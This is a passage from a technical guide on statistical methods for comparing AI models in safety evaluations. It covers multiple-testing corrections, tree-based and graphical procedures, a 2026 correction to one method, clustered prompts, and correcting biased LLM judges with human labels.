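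A tree does not have this problem in the same form, because its gates follow from logic. If deception got worse, the null for its block is also false, so the evaluator has reason to expect a rejection there, although a poor block statistic may miss the change. When claims are ordered by importance, the gates lack this logical link. Weapons advice can stay the same while deception gets much worse, so failing to reject the null for weapons advice is no reason to skip the test for deception.

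European regulators go further and advise against correcting for multiplicity when the tests only flag possible risks. EMEA's *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (2002) calls such a correction "counterproductive for considerations of safety". It adds that a large difference in a serious adverse effect is a concern regardless of its p-value. Benda (2017) repeats the advice in *Regulatory issues with multiplicity*, a presentation on the guideline meant to replace that document. A safety team could likewise skip the correction for internal flags and then check them with new prompts.

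For formal claims of harm, the evaluator can prioritise more serious behaviours without a gate by giving them larger shares of α. The FDA allows unequal Bonferroni weights, such as 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for four endpoints, which split α = 0.05 into significance levels of 0.02, 0.015, 0.01 and 0.005. Weapons advice could be tested at 0.02, and a p-value of 0.001 for deception would still be significant at any of the four levels.

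### Fixing the order and the graph in advance

The proof for the fixed sequence requires an order that does not depend on the results. Suppose the evaluator instead sorts the seven behaviours by p-value after the run and tests them in that order. She certifies five and stops at the sixth, whose p-value is 0.20. She would have certified the same five by testing every behaviour at 0.05 without a correction. If all seven failure rates were at their limits and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false certificate would be 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%.

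Even if the critical behaviours stay first, the problem remains if she can rearrange them. Of the six possible orders for the three critical behaviours, two give two critical claims, two give one, and the two that start with deceiving overseers give none. With a graph, she could also move α after seeing the results. If she put the whole 0.05 on the critical behaviour with the smallest p-value, the chance of a false certificate would be about 14% when all three nulls are true and the tests are independent.

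The FDA therefore expects companies to specify their endpoints, analyses and testing procedure in advance, and not to change the plan after they learn which patients received which treatment. In a safety evaluation, the written plan should also include the order of the claims, the starting levels and the weight of every arrow, and it should be dated before anyone scores an answer. If a result looks important but the plan does not allow a claim, the evaluator can report the result as exploratory and run a new test. EMEA recommends further study when, for example, a drug appears to reduce deaths but the trial failed on its primary endpoint.

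An evaluator with no good reason for a particular order can learn one from part of the data, as *Learn then Test* proposed. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) describes this as a way to choose a graph when the hypotheses have no clear structure. The evaluator uses half the prompts to choose the order and tests only on the other half. Halving the test data is a considerable drawback, since 600 prompts per behaviour would leave 300 for testing, just enough to certify a 1% limit with no failures. The method makes most sense for ordering similarly serious behaviours.

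She also has to fix α before seeing the data. *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values* (Hartog and Lei, 2026) shows that closed testing with p-values generally loses its guarantee if she chooses α afterwards. The paper extends the graphical approach to *e-values*, which are measures of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 when the null is true. E-values allow her to choose α after seeing the data, but with a fixed number of prompts they can be much less powerful than the best p-values.

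An evaluator can legitimately make some changes during an evaluation if she has planned for them. Brannath and Fischer (2026), in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, describe two-stage trials in which the analyst decides in advance how the first-stage results will set the error allowance for the second stage. Under the null hypothesis, this allowance must average no more than α. One such rule multiplies the p-values from two independent stages and rejects if the product is at most 0.0087, for an overall level of 0.05. If the first stage of a test on cyberattacks gives a p-value of 0.10, the evaluator can change the number of prompts or the test statistic for the second stage, as long as she tests the new data at level 0.0087/0.10 = 0.087.

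## Testing each level at the full α, and the correction of 2026

Meinshausen's procedure tests a single behaviour in the invented suite at 0.0021, so it can identify which behaviour deteriorated only if the deterioration is large. In February 2026 Bowers and colleagues proposed a less strict rule, which tests each node at the full 0.05, starting at the root, and stops on any branch where a test fails to reject. They also gave a calculation to check in advance whether this rule gives strong control, and reported that it did in all 25 education trials they examined. In August 2026 they published a correction that reversed that conclusion and withdrew one of their theorems.

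The invented suite shows the appeal of the rule. The tests of the root and block A reject as before, and testing stops at blocks B, C and D. The evaluator then tests the six behaviours in block A at 0.05 instead of 0.0021. With 18 failures, weapons advice still narrowly misses rejection, but 19 would have been enough, compared with 27 under Meinshausen's procedure.

### Why the stopping rule gives weak control

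If no behaviour got worse, any false alarm must start with a false rejection at the root, which happens at most 5% of the time. The stopping rule therefore gives weak control for a tree of any shape, even if the tests depend on one another. Bowers and colleagues simulated trees with up to 524,287 nodes in which every null was true. The highest FWER was 0.055, within simulation error of 0.05. The correction does not affect this result.

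Weak control may be enough for internal screening, where the team will check each finding with new prompts. Bowers and colleagues point out that the popular Benjamini–Hochberg procedure also controls the FWER only weakly. But Benjamini–Hochberg still controls the false discovery rate when some nulls are false, and they have no such result for their own procedure.

### How a powerful root test breaks strong control

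Suppose block A has become so much worse that the root test nearly always rejects. Blocks B, C and D have not changed, but the evaluator now tests each of them at 0.05. The root test no longer protects against false alarms in these three blocks, because the real change in A makes it reject. If the three tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³, or about 0.14. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About Multiple Comparisons*, a guide for researchers who run field experiments, gives the same figure for three true nulls tested without a tree.

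The problem grows with each level. If only weapons advice has worsened, but by enough that the tests of the root and block A nearly always reject, the evaluator also tests the five unchanged behaviours in block A. She then has eight chances of a false alarm, and the FWER can reach 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 0.34. Higher power raises the error rate here because the evaluator goes on to test more true nulls.

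Closed testing would prevent this, because the evaluator would have to reject the true null that B, C and D are all unchanged before she could reject the null for block B. The tree has no node for that combination, so she goes straight from the root to block B. With only two blocks, no combination is missing. If the root null is false, at most one of the two blocks is unchanged, so she can test both at the full 0.05 and still have strong control for claims about the blocks.

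Bowers and colleagues demonstrated the problem themselves by simulating a tree with four branches below the root and 64 leaves. Much like in the invented suite, all 16 leaves on one branch had an effect and the other three branches had none. Over 10,000 simulations, the FWER was 0.147. They drew the p-values at different levels independently, so these false alarms did not come from using the same data twice.

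### Boundary nulls and the error load

Bowers and colleagues predict the size of the error using the same topmost true nulls that appear in the proof of Meinshausen's procedure. They call these *boundary nulls*. A boundary null is a true null whose parent is false, or the root if nothing got worse. As in that proof, the FWER is the probability of rejecting at least one boundary null.

A false alarm at a boundary null requires two events: testing has to reach it, and its own test then has to reject. Let θⱼ be the probability that the evaluator rejects node j once testing has reached it. The probability of reaching node i is the product of θⱼ over all the nodes above it. If every node has level α, then

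FWER ≤ α × Σᵢ Πⱼ θⱼ

where the sum runs over the boundary nulls i and each product runs over the nodes j above i. In the example with three unchanged blocks, each product is close to 1, so the bound is 0.05 × 3 = 0.15.

This formula assumes conditional validity, which for a true null i means

P(pᵢ ≤ α | testing reaches i) ≤ α.

Tests that reuse the same answers at several levels can violate this, as the block tests in the invented suite do.

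Simulations with independent p-values follow the formula closely. Bowers and colleagues simulated a small binary tree with one affected leaf and increased the effect size. As the sum over boundary nulls rose from 0.31 to 2.41, the FWER rose from 0.015 to 0.117, passing 0.05 at about the point where the sum passed 1.

The evaluator cannot calculate this sum before the run, since she does not know which nulls are true. The *error load* is a worst-case version that counts every node below the root. Level 1 is the root, and θ̂ⱼ is the power she expects at node j for an effect size that she fixes in advance. The load of level ℓ, and the total for a tree with L levels, are

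G_ℓ = Σ Πⱼ θ̂ⱼ, summed over all nodes at level ℓ

error load = G₂ + G₃ + … + G_L.

Testing every node at 0.05 gives strong control of the FWER if the total is at most 1, conditional validity holds, and the power estimates are not too low. A total above 1 does not prove that the FWER is too high, because the nodes it counts cannot all be boundary nulls at once.

The invented suite has four blocks and 24 behaviours, so its error load is 4θ̂ for the blocks plus 24θ̂ times the power of a block test, where θ̂ is the power of the root test. Even a test with nothing to detect rejects 5% of the time, so the load is at least 4θ̂ + 1.2θ̂ = 5.2θ̂. An evaluator can skip the adjustment only if the load is 1 or less, which requires a root test with at most 19% power. Such a test would miss at least four in five deteriorations, which is too many for a safety evaluation.

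### The adjusted levels

When the load is above 1, Bowers and colleagues tighten the level at each depth to

α_ℓ = min(α, α/G_ℓ).

In the tree with 64 leaves, the correction reduced the FWER from 0.147 to 0.038. The proof covers trees in which every node has the same number of children. The same argument works for the invented suite, where nodes at the same level have the same number of children.

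If the evaluator assumes that the tests of the root and the blocks always reject, the load is 4 for the blocks and 24 for the behaviours. Their levels are then 0.05/4 = 0.0125 and 0.05/24 = 0.0021, as in Meinshausen's procedure. The new method is more lenient only to the extent that she assumes her tests are weak. Suppose she plans for all six behaviours in block A to rise from 5% to 9%, which gives the root test 69% power. The level for each block is then 0.05/(4 × 0.69) = 0.018. If the deterioration is in fact large enough for the root test to reject every time, the chance of a false alarm among the three unchanged blocks is 1 − 0.982³, or about 5.3%. The excess over 5% is small here, but the method relies on a guess about how bad the new model is, which Meinshausen's procedure does not require.

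Most real suites have blocks of different sizes, and the formula can then fail even with correct power estimates. In a small uneven tree, it gave a simulated FWER of 0.055. Bowers and colleagues therefore multiply the significance level at each depth below the root by a weight w_ℓ, and these weights add up to at most 1. With equal weights, a three-level tree gets half the original significance level at each depth below the root. If the tests always reject, the significance levels in the invented suite would be 0.00625 for a block and 0.00104 for a behaviour, half of what Meinshausen allows.

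### A simulated trial with 44 groups

The main evidence for the method's power comes from simulations that Bowers and colleagues based on the Detroit Promise Program. The tree has 65 nodes: the whole trial, five colleges, 15 yearly cohorts and 44 groups of 50 students. The groups are the leaves, like single behaviours in a safety suite. The treatment has an effect of 0.30 standard deviations in nine of the groups, all in the same college.

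| Procedure | Affected groups found, of 9 (mean) | Found at least one | FWER, groups only | FWER, all nodes | Effect of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-down, every test at 0.05 | 0.80 | 34.0% | 0.038 | 0.077 | Simulated figures unchanged |
| Top-down, adjusted levels | 0.22 | 16.7% | 0.003 | 0.019 | Simulated figures unchanged |
| Adjusted levels, equal weights | 0.09 | 7.8% | 0.001 | Not reported | Simulated figures unchanged |
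| Adjusted levels, pruning | 0.28 | 20.5% | 0.004 | Not reported | **Affected: no guarantee of control** |
| Pruning, equal weights | 0.42 | 25.9% | 0.003 | Not reported | **Affected: guarantee withdrawn** |
| Inheritance procedure | 0.04 | Not reported | 0.000 | 0.019 | None |
| Hommel, no tree | 0.09 | 8.5% | 0.024 | Does not apply | None |

Pruning means recalculating the error load after each level, using only the branches still open. The correction also applies to the paper's error load of 8.85 for this design. A corrected figure would still be above 1, because the five colleges alone contribute about 5 when the root test has high planned power.

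The apparent fourfold advantage over Hommel in the first row comes with an FWER below 0.05 only if wrongly rejecting a whole college does not count as an error. For a safety team, reporting that a block got worse when it did not is an error, and by that standard the procedure's FWER is 0.077. In one simulated run with a larger effect, an unaffected college had a p-value of 0.020, so the procedure rejected it, went on to test its groups, and falsely rejected two of them. At the adjusted level of 0.05/5 = 0.01, the college would not have been rejected and its groups would not have been tested.

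The top-down procedure's advantage over Hommel shrinks with each step towards a proper guarantee. With adjusted levels, it finds at least one affected group about twice as often. But the cohorts contain between one and four groups, so the tree is uneven and the general guarantee requires weights. With equal weights, the procedure does no better than Hommel at finding single groups. Bowers and colleagues show that the weights are unnecessary if all the effects are in one college, but an evaluator rarely knows that a new model has got worse in only one block.

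The tree is more useful for claims about whole colleges. The unadjusted procedure identified the affected college in 37.4% of simulations, and the adjustment lowered this only slightly, to 35.5%. Hommel, as applied to the 44 groups, cannot support such claims. In the real Detroit data, where half the groups had 20 students or fewer, top-down testing rejected only the root null.

### What the correction changed

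The August 2026 correction concerns the error loads, the theorem on pruning and the comparison with Hommel in real trials from MDRC, a US organisation that evaluates social programmes.

| Result | Original version | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Weak control from the stopping rule | Proved | Unchanged |
| Error loads in the 25 MDRC trials | 0.025 to 0.051 | 1.12 to 40.9 |
| Strong control in those trials with every test at 0.05 | Claimed for all 25 | Not established for any |
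| Adjusted levels without pruning | Proved, given conditional validity | Still stands, but conditional validity is unproved for these tests |
| Adjusted levels with pruning | Proved | Withdrawn |
| Returning to 0.05 once few branches remain | Proved | Withdrawn |
| Single groups found in the trials (Hommel: 34) | 42 | At most 33 |

The wrong error loads came from several mistakes in the code. It multiplied each node's probability of being reached by the node's own chance of rejection, and it started the sum at the root instead of one level below. It used statistical weights instead of numbers of students, and one-tailed power although the tests were two-tailed. It also counted only the part of the tree that testing had reached, although the load should depend only on the design. The corrected figures assume an effect of 0.20 standard deviations, the size that Bowers and colleagues used for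 planning.

A simple check would have shown that error loads of 0.025 to 0.051 were impossible. Any root with at least two children has a load of at least 2 × 0.05 = 0.10, because a test rejects 5% of the time even when there is no effect to find. Bowers and colleagues had argued from the incorrect loads that their assumptions could be wrong by a factor of nearly 20 without harm, but that margin no longer exists.

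The mistake also affected users of manytestsr, their R package that implements the method. According to its change log, the package returns the full α at every level whenever the calculated load is at most 1, so an understated load switched off the adjustment without warning. From version 0.0.4.1008 on, the package stops with an error if the user supplies weights instead of headcounts. Anyone who relied on an earlier version should recalculate. The package's introduction already included the caution that "not all procedures have proven statistical properties yet".

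The pruning theorem's failure is more fundamental, because no change to the code can repair it. Bowers and colleagues list every possible outcome of a counterexample and calculate an exact FWER of 0.063, although all the theorem's conditions hold, including conditional validity. They have not yet published their account of where the proof fails, but it likely discounts the same risk twice. Suppose testing has a 50% chance of reaching each of two true nulls and always reaches exactly one of them. Before the run, their combined load is 1. Once testing has reached one, pruning drops the other and leaves a load of 0.5, so the level for the remaining test doubles. But that test is now certain to take place, so the discount for possibly not reaching it no longer applies, and the chance of a false alarm is twice what the evaluator planned for.

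The proof checker Lean had verified the algebra behind the paper's theorems on error control, but this fault would lie in the probability argument that led to the algebra, which Lean had not verified.

Without pruning, the method loses most of its claimed advantage in finding single leaves. The original paper reported 42 affected groups in the MDRC trials, compared with 34 for Hommel and 32 for the inheritance procedure. At most 33 of the 42 are still detected at the corrected levels, so the ranking may reverse. A second simulation, based on a US job-training programme with 99 centres in nine regions, supports the same conclusion. Testing everything at 0.05 gave an FWER of 0.362. Pruning gave 0.058, which Bowers and colleagues first described as near the limit and now regard as the theorem failing in practice. The adjusted levels without pruning kept the FWER at 0.007 but found an average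 of 0.59 affected centres, compared with 0.95 for Hommel. They also found an average of 1.25 affected regions, which Hommel did not test. The error load for this design was also wrong and has been corrected from 5.5 to 38.2.

The fourth version of the paper, dated 18 August 2026, appears to be the latest. It keeps the withdrawn passages, with warnings beside them, and says a fully corrected version will include a repaired pruning schedule. An evaluator who wants to use pruning should wait for that version.

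### Fresh answers at each level

The adjusted levels without pruning still depend on conditional validity, which is hard to establish in an education trial. A test of a college and a test of one of its cohorts use some of the same students, and the researchers cannot repeat the year with new ones. *Multiple conditional randomization tests for lagged and spillover treatment effects* (2021) addresses a similar problem in medical trials where patients switch from control to treatment at random times. The simplest tests for a delayed effect are not independent of each other, so the paper constructs a set of independent tests.

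An AI evaluator can get independent tests more easily by asking the models again. She tests the root with one set of answers, the blocks with a new set, and the behaviours in any rejected block with a third. If the prompts are fixed and the models sample each answer independently, the chance variation in the new answers doesn't depend on the earlier results, so conditional validity holds.

Using fresh answers noticeably reduces false alarms on the invented suite, but not to the 0.05 limit. Suppose the true failure rates in block A rose from 5% to 9% and nothing else changed, so the root test rejects 69% of the time. If the evaluator reuses the answers, her test of block B at 0.05 gives a false alarm about 6.9% of the time once the root test has rejected, and the overall chance of at least one false alarm among blocks B, C and D is about 0.136. With fresh answers, each test gives a false alarm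 5% of the time, so the chance of at least one in the three tests is 0.143 once the root test has rejected, and the overall chance is 0.69 × 0.143, or about 0.099. This is about twice the limit because she is still testing three unchanged blocks at 0.05.

Fresh answers therefore do not lower the error load, which depends on the shape of the tree and the power of the tests. The simulated tree with an FWER of 0.147 already had independent p-values at every level. Fresh answers also do not make the pruning theorem hold, since the counterexample satisfies conditional validity exactly. They only satisfy the condition that was missing for the adjusted levels without pruning.

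The independence also has limits. A model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt would repeat its first set of answers. And if the evaluator wants to make claims about a wider population of prompts, she would need new prompts as well as fresh answers, because a set of prompts that happens to be unusually hard for the new model would affect every level in the same direction.

Collecting fresh answers for each level takes 10,800 answers from each model: 4,800 for the root, 4,800 for the four blocks and 1,200 for the six behaviours in block A. She could instead collect slightly fewer, 9,600 from each model, by taking two answers to every prompt, and use them all at every level of Meinshausen's procedure. The root test would then have 92% power instead of 69%. If weapons advice rose from 5% to 9%, its own test would have a 26% chance of detecting the rise at level 0.0021. With fresh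 answers, the adjusted level would be about 0.0031, but the test would use only 200 answers from each model, and the chance would be 12%.

Meinshausen's procedure is therefore the safer default for naming blocks or behaviours, and it usually makes better use of compute. Fresh answers are more useful when the evaluator wants to choose the next test after seeing the block results, for example by replacing a pooled count with graded scores. Fresh answers keep that test valid, but she still has to use the stricter level.

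## Correlated prompts, behaviours and judges

Fresh answers remove one kind of dependence from an evaluation, but others remain. The results of different blocks can be correlated, which does not invalidate the tree's guarantee. Prompts written from the same template can succeed or fail together, which can make a block's p-value far too small. One judge can also make the same mistake in every block, which can produce false findings that look more convincing as the evaluator collects more data.

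### When blocks or behaviours vary together

Suppose the judge scores every answer for behaviours in several blocks. If the new model happens to give a few unusually bad answers, the failure counts of all those blocks rise together, so their p-values are correlated. Meinshausen's procedure and Holm's still control the family-wise error rate, because neither assumes independence, but positive correlation makes them stricter than necessary.

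The Westfall–Young method, published in 1993, is meant to recover the lost power. The evaluator swaps labels as she would for the maximum statistic, but records the smallest of the 24 p-values after each round of swaps. Her threshold is the 5th percentile of these minima. It would be about 0.0021 for 24 independent tests and 0.05 for 24 copies of one test. After each rejection she recalculates the threshold for the remaining behaviours, much as in Holm's procedure.

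*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* tested this method in simulations with 3 to 20 models or prompts that shared the same 15 to 1,000 test items. The simulations compared every pair, so the comparisons were strongly correlated. In the table below, power is the chance of showing that the best model or prompt differs from all the others.

| Correction | FWER, pass/fail scores | FWER, continuous scores | Power, pass/fail scores | Power, continuous scores |
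|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holm | 0.023 | 0.031 | 21.9% | 40.5% |
| Romano–Wolf | 0.035 | 0.040 | 22.8% | 41.5% |
| Westfall–Young | 0.046 | 0.049 | 22.9% | 41.6% |

Westfall–Young used nearly all of the permitted 5%, but this raised power by only about one percentage point. It also exceeded the limit in some cases, with an FWER of 0.069 for pass/fail scores on 50 items. The paper prefers Romano–Wolf, a related resampling method, for 30 items or more, but warns against it when any group has fewer than five of the rarer outcome. Serious failures are often that rare in safety evaluations. The paper recommends Shaffer's procedure for such cases, which gains power from the logical links between pairwise comparisons. The nulls for 24 separate behaviours have no such links, so Shaffer's procedure would give the same results as Holm's. Holm is therefore a reasonable default for a list of behaviours,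 even when they are correlated.

### Prompts from the same template

Evaluators often write a few dozen templates and fill in the details automatically. Suppose the 1,200 prompts in block A came from 40 templates, each supplying 30 prompts, five for each of the six behaviours. If the new model handles the wording of one template badly, it will probably fail on many of that template's 30 prompts, so they contain less information than 30 unrelated prompts.

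The *design effect* is the factor by which this correlation inflates the variance of a mean. Let σ² be the variance of one prompt's score, m the number of prompts per template, and ρ the correlation between two prompts from the same template. The total score for a template has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ², whereas m unrelated prompts would have a total variance of mσ². Dividing the first by the second gives

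design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

When the evaluator compares two models, the score for each prompt is the difference between the models' scores, so ρ is the correlation between those differences. A template that is equally hard for both models doesn't increase ρ, because its effect cancels out in the difference.

With 30 prompts per template and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9. The standard error grows by a factor of √3.9, or 1.97, and every z-value shrinks by the same factor. The table shows the result for the invented suite, assuming the other blocks also have 40 templates each.

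| ρ | Design effect | Root: z and p (level 0.05) | Block A: z and p (level 0.0125) | Result of the tree procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.15, 0.016 | 3.84, 0.00006 | Rejects the root and block A |
| 0.01 | 1.29 | 1.89, 0.029 | 3.38, 0.0004 | Rejects the root and block A |
| 0.05 | 2.45 | 1.37, 0.085 | 2.45, 0.007 | Stops at the root |
| 0.1 | 3.9 | 1.09, 0.14 | 1.94, 0.026 | Stops at the root |

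The root test loses significance at any correlation above about 0.024. At ρ = 0.1, testing therefore stops at the root, and block A would not be significant at its own level even without a root test. Four separate trees would still detect the change in block A at ρ = 0.05, which is another reason to use them.

Ignoring the correlation causes many false alarms. Suppose the new model is no worse on prompts of this kind in general. At ρ = 0.1, an uncorrected root test at 0.05 would reject about 20% of the time, and an uncorrected block test at 0.0125 would reject about 13% of the time. The tree procedure cannot correct this, because its proof requires a valid p-value at every node.

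Writing more templates helps much more than generating more prompts from each one. At ρ = 0.1, the 1,200 prompts in block A give about as much information as 1,200/3.9 = 308 independent prompts. Adding prompts from the same 40 templates can never raise that number above 40/0.1 = 400. If the evaluator instead wrote 400 templates for the block and used three prompts from each, the design effect would be only 1.2. Block A's z would be 3.51, and with the same change in the other blocks the root's p-value would be 0.025, so she could reject both nulls.

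### Which claims need the correction

The evaluator needs this correction only if she is making a claim about new templates. If her claim covers only the prompts in the suite, the label-swapping test is valid without it, because the models still sample their answers independently. A template that the new model handles badly is then part of what she is measuring.

The results can show that the new model is worse on this suite without showing that it would be worse on new templates. Block A has 48 more failures with the new model. Suppose they all come from two templates, with 24 extra failures on each, and the two models have equal totals on each of the other 38. Swapping labels prompt by prompt gives a p-value well below 0.001, so the new model is clearly worse on this suite. To test a claim about new templates, the evaluator can swap the labels on all 30 prompts from a template together.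 Random swaps leave the new model with more failures on both of the differing templates one time in four, so the p-value is 0.25. She should still report the two templates, because an attacker needs only one wording that works.

Swapping whole templates works only if enough of them show a difference, because with k such templates the smallest possible p-value is 1/2ᵏ. A block therefore needs at least seven to pass its level of 0.0125, and a single behaviour needs at least nine to pass 0.0021. The method also assumes that if the new model is no worse in general, a template difference of a given size is equally likely to favour either model.

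*Clustered standard errors* are the more common solution, and economists and other social scientists used them long before AI evaluators did. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied them to language models. The method needs no estimate of ρ. If sᵢ꜀ is the score on question i in cluster c, s̄ the overall mean and n the number of questions, then

SE²(clustered) = SE²(ordinary) + (1/n²) Σ꜀ Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ (sᵢ꜀ − s̄)(sⱼ꜀ − s̄).

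The added term is large when scores on questions in the same cluster tend to be above or below the mean together. The evaluator compares two models using the difference between their scores on each question.

Miller calculated clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. Squaring these ratios gives design effects of about 9.3, 3.5 and 1.2. If the clusters were equal in size, ρ would be roughly 0.54, 0.28 and 0.09. These figures come from single models on tests of ability, and the differences between two models may be less correlated. Still, they suggest that ρ = 0.1 is not an extreme assumption.

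Miller splits the variance into a part from the choice of questions and a part from random sampling of the answers. Asking the models the same questions again reduces only the second part. In his example, where difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a second answer to each question cuts the total variance by a third, and no number of repetitions can cut it by more than two thirds.

Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters, so an evaluator with ten templates should not rely on them. Otherwise they are easy to use, and *evalci* (2026) provides a Python library that combines clustered and paired comparisons with corrections for multiple testing.

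### Finding the clusters

If the evaluator did not write the prompts, she may not know which ones belong together. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, group prompts automatically. They convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and put prompts with similar embeddings in the same cluster. They found some clustering in all 15 benchmarks or parts of benchmarks they examined, including three parts of HarmBench.

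They then ran two small models 25 times on four sets of attack prompts from Garak, a security testing tool. Depending on the set and model, there were 1.3 to 5.6 times as many prompts as clusters. They describe this ratio as the factor by which the usual methods overestimate the number of independent prompts. This estimate is probably too pessimistic because it counts each cluster as a single prompt, as if ρ were 1.

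The clusters can also change which model looks safer. On one of the four sets, the attacks succeeded 31% of the time against one model and 21% against the other. When Llewellyn and colleagues gave each cluster equal weight, the rates were 26% and 24%. When they used clusters that people had labelled, the rates were 20% and 23%, which reversed the order. The change comes partly from the weighting. Weighting clusters equally measures something different from weighting prompts equally, and the evaluator has to choose one in advance.

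Their intervals describe the average over the clusters in the benchmark and leave out the variation that new clusters would add, so they can't replace clustered standard errors. For the first model, the interval even narrowed, from 22–40% to 24–28%. An evaluator making claims about new templates could use this method's clusters in a clustered or template-level test. She should form them from the prompt text alone, because the method also uses the models' results to choose the number of clusters.

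### Errors that every block shares

Suppose both models fail on 240 of the suite's 4,800 prompts, so the failure rate has not changed. The judge finds all these failures, but it also wrongly flags 1% of the new model's answers, perhaps because the new model discusses dangerous requests at length before refusing them. The evaluator counts 288 failures for the new model and 240 for the old one. These are the same totals as in the invented suite, so the root test rejects again, with p = 0.016.

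Collecting more data makes this problem worse. If the false flags are spread evenly, each block has 72 failures against 60 and a p-value of 0.14, so the tree procedure rejects only the root. With six times as many prompts, the p-value for each block would be about 0.004, and the evaluator would report that all four blocks had got worse. Clustered standard errors would not help either, because the judge makes the same mistake on every template.

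When comparing two models, the evaluator can tolerate judge errors that are equally common for both. Suppose the judge catches 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. A model with a true failure rate of 5% will appear to fail 0.8 × 5% + 0.02 × 95% = 5.9% of the time, and one with a true rate of 9% will appear to fail 9.0% of the time. The difference shrinks from 4 points to 3.1, which reduces power somewhat, but two equally safe models still get the same score on average. Equal errors do matter for a claim of safety, because the evaluator compares the failure rate with a fixed limit.

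A judge's accuracy often depends on which model it is judging. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with 6,642 human labels. On answers to plain harmful requests, HarmBench's judge was right 45% of the time for one model and 58% for another, in samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. These were unusually hard cases, because people labelled only answers that another AI judge had flagged as harmful. Accuracy on all answers would be higher, since many refusals are easy to recognise. But when accuracy varies by model, the judge can make models appear to differ when they don't.

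A judge's errors can depend on the style of the answers. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changes such as a different output style raised the share of harmful answers a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points on the same dataset. Errors can also depend on how similar the tested model is to the judge. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge answers to difficult knowledge questions. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%). All nine judges favoured models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after adjustment for accuracy. Developers who use an older version of their own model as the judge should therefore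 expect some bias, which may hide harms in the new version.

A panel of judges helps only if the judges make different mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found behaviours on which the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, so panels may become less useful over time.

System prompts and tools can cause the same problem. If a search tool fails more often during the new model's run, every behaviour that depends on it may change. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) warn in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that such inconsistencies in method can make fair comparisons impossible. Running both models at the same time with identical settings removes the accidental differences. But a result from a single system prompt still applies only to that prompt, however many answers the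 evaluator collects. To generalise, she must treat each system prompt as a cluster. If the new model does worse under all five system prompts she tries, swapping the two models' labels gives a p-value of 1/32, or 0.031. That is low enough for a single test at 0.05 but not for a block tested at 0.0125.

### Correcting the judge with human labels

Scoring more answers with the same judge cannot reveal the judge's errors, so the evaluator needs humans to label some of the answers. She should choose these at random from both models and hide from the labellers which model wrote each one. The sample has to include answers that the judge passed, or she cannot estimate how many harmful answers it misses.

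Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use such labels to test whether one model's failure rate is below a limit α, which here is a failure rate and not a significance level. They estimate the judge's true positive rate (TPR), the share of harmful answers that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless answers that it flags. A model exactly at the limit would then have a flag rate of

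α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α.

The model passes if its flag rate is below α′ by a margin that allows for chance variation in the judge's scores and uncertainty about the two error rates. The margin is based on a normal approximation, so the limit on false certificates is not exact in small samples, and Feng and colleagues warn that it may be inaccurate when failures are rare.

The method works poorly for the strict limits that safety evaluations often need. Suppose the limit is 1%, and the judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. Then α′ is 0.02 + 0.88 × 0.01 = 2.88%. With 10,000 answers scored by the judge and human labels for 500 harmless and 50 harmful ones, a model passes only if its flag rate is below about 1.8%. Even a perfectly safe model would usually fail, because false positives alone would give it a flag rate of about 2%. Giving that model an 80%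 chance of passing would take human labels for roughly 2,000 harmless answers. A direct test needs only 299 human-labelled answers with no failures, so the evaluator would do better without the judge. Feng and colleagues prove that their test is more powerful than a direct one only if the judge is accurate enough, and that this requirement becomes stricter as the model's failure rate falls. In the simulations where their method did well, the limit was 25%.

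To compare two models, the evaluator can use *prediction-powered inference*. She calculates the difference between the models from all the judge's scores, then adds the average amount by which the human labels change that difference in the random sample. If people label 500 answers from each model in the example with 288 failures against 240, they will find about five false flags among the new model's answers and none among the old model's. On average, the correction reduces the false 1-point difference to zero. It also raises the standard error from 0.47 to about 0.64 points, so a difference must now be about 1.1 points, instead of 0.8, to be significant at 0.05.

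A less accurate judge adds much less information. If r is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* gives the value of a combined sample, in human labels, as

N(labelled) / (1 − r² × (1 − N(labelled)/N(total))).

The paper recommends an r² of at least 0.4. At that value, 500 human labels and 4,800 judge scores together give about the same precision as 780 human labels alone.

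The same paper shows how easily omitting this correction can mislead a careful researcher. Six AI judges from different providers scored 860 student essays on four topics. Their average scores agreed well with a human-labelled sample, with a kappa of 0.66 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Tests on the judges' scores found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), and three of the six pairwise comparisons were significant after Holm correction. But the human scores for all the essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The panel had rated one topic a little too high and another a little too low. With 30 human labels per topic, the corrected test gave p = 0.31. Across 300 different random samples of labels, the corrected test found a significant difference in 5%.

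High agreement with people is therefore not enough to justify using the judge's scores uncorrected. In the paper's simulations of pass/fail scores, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 could produce false positives 37% of the time.

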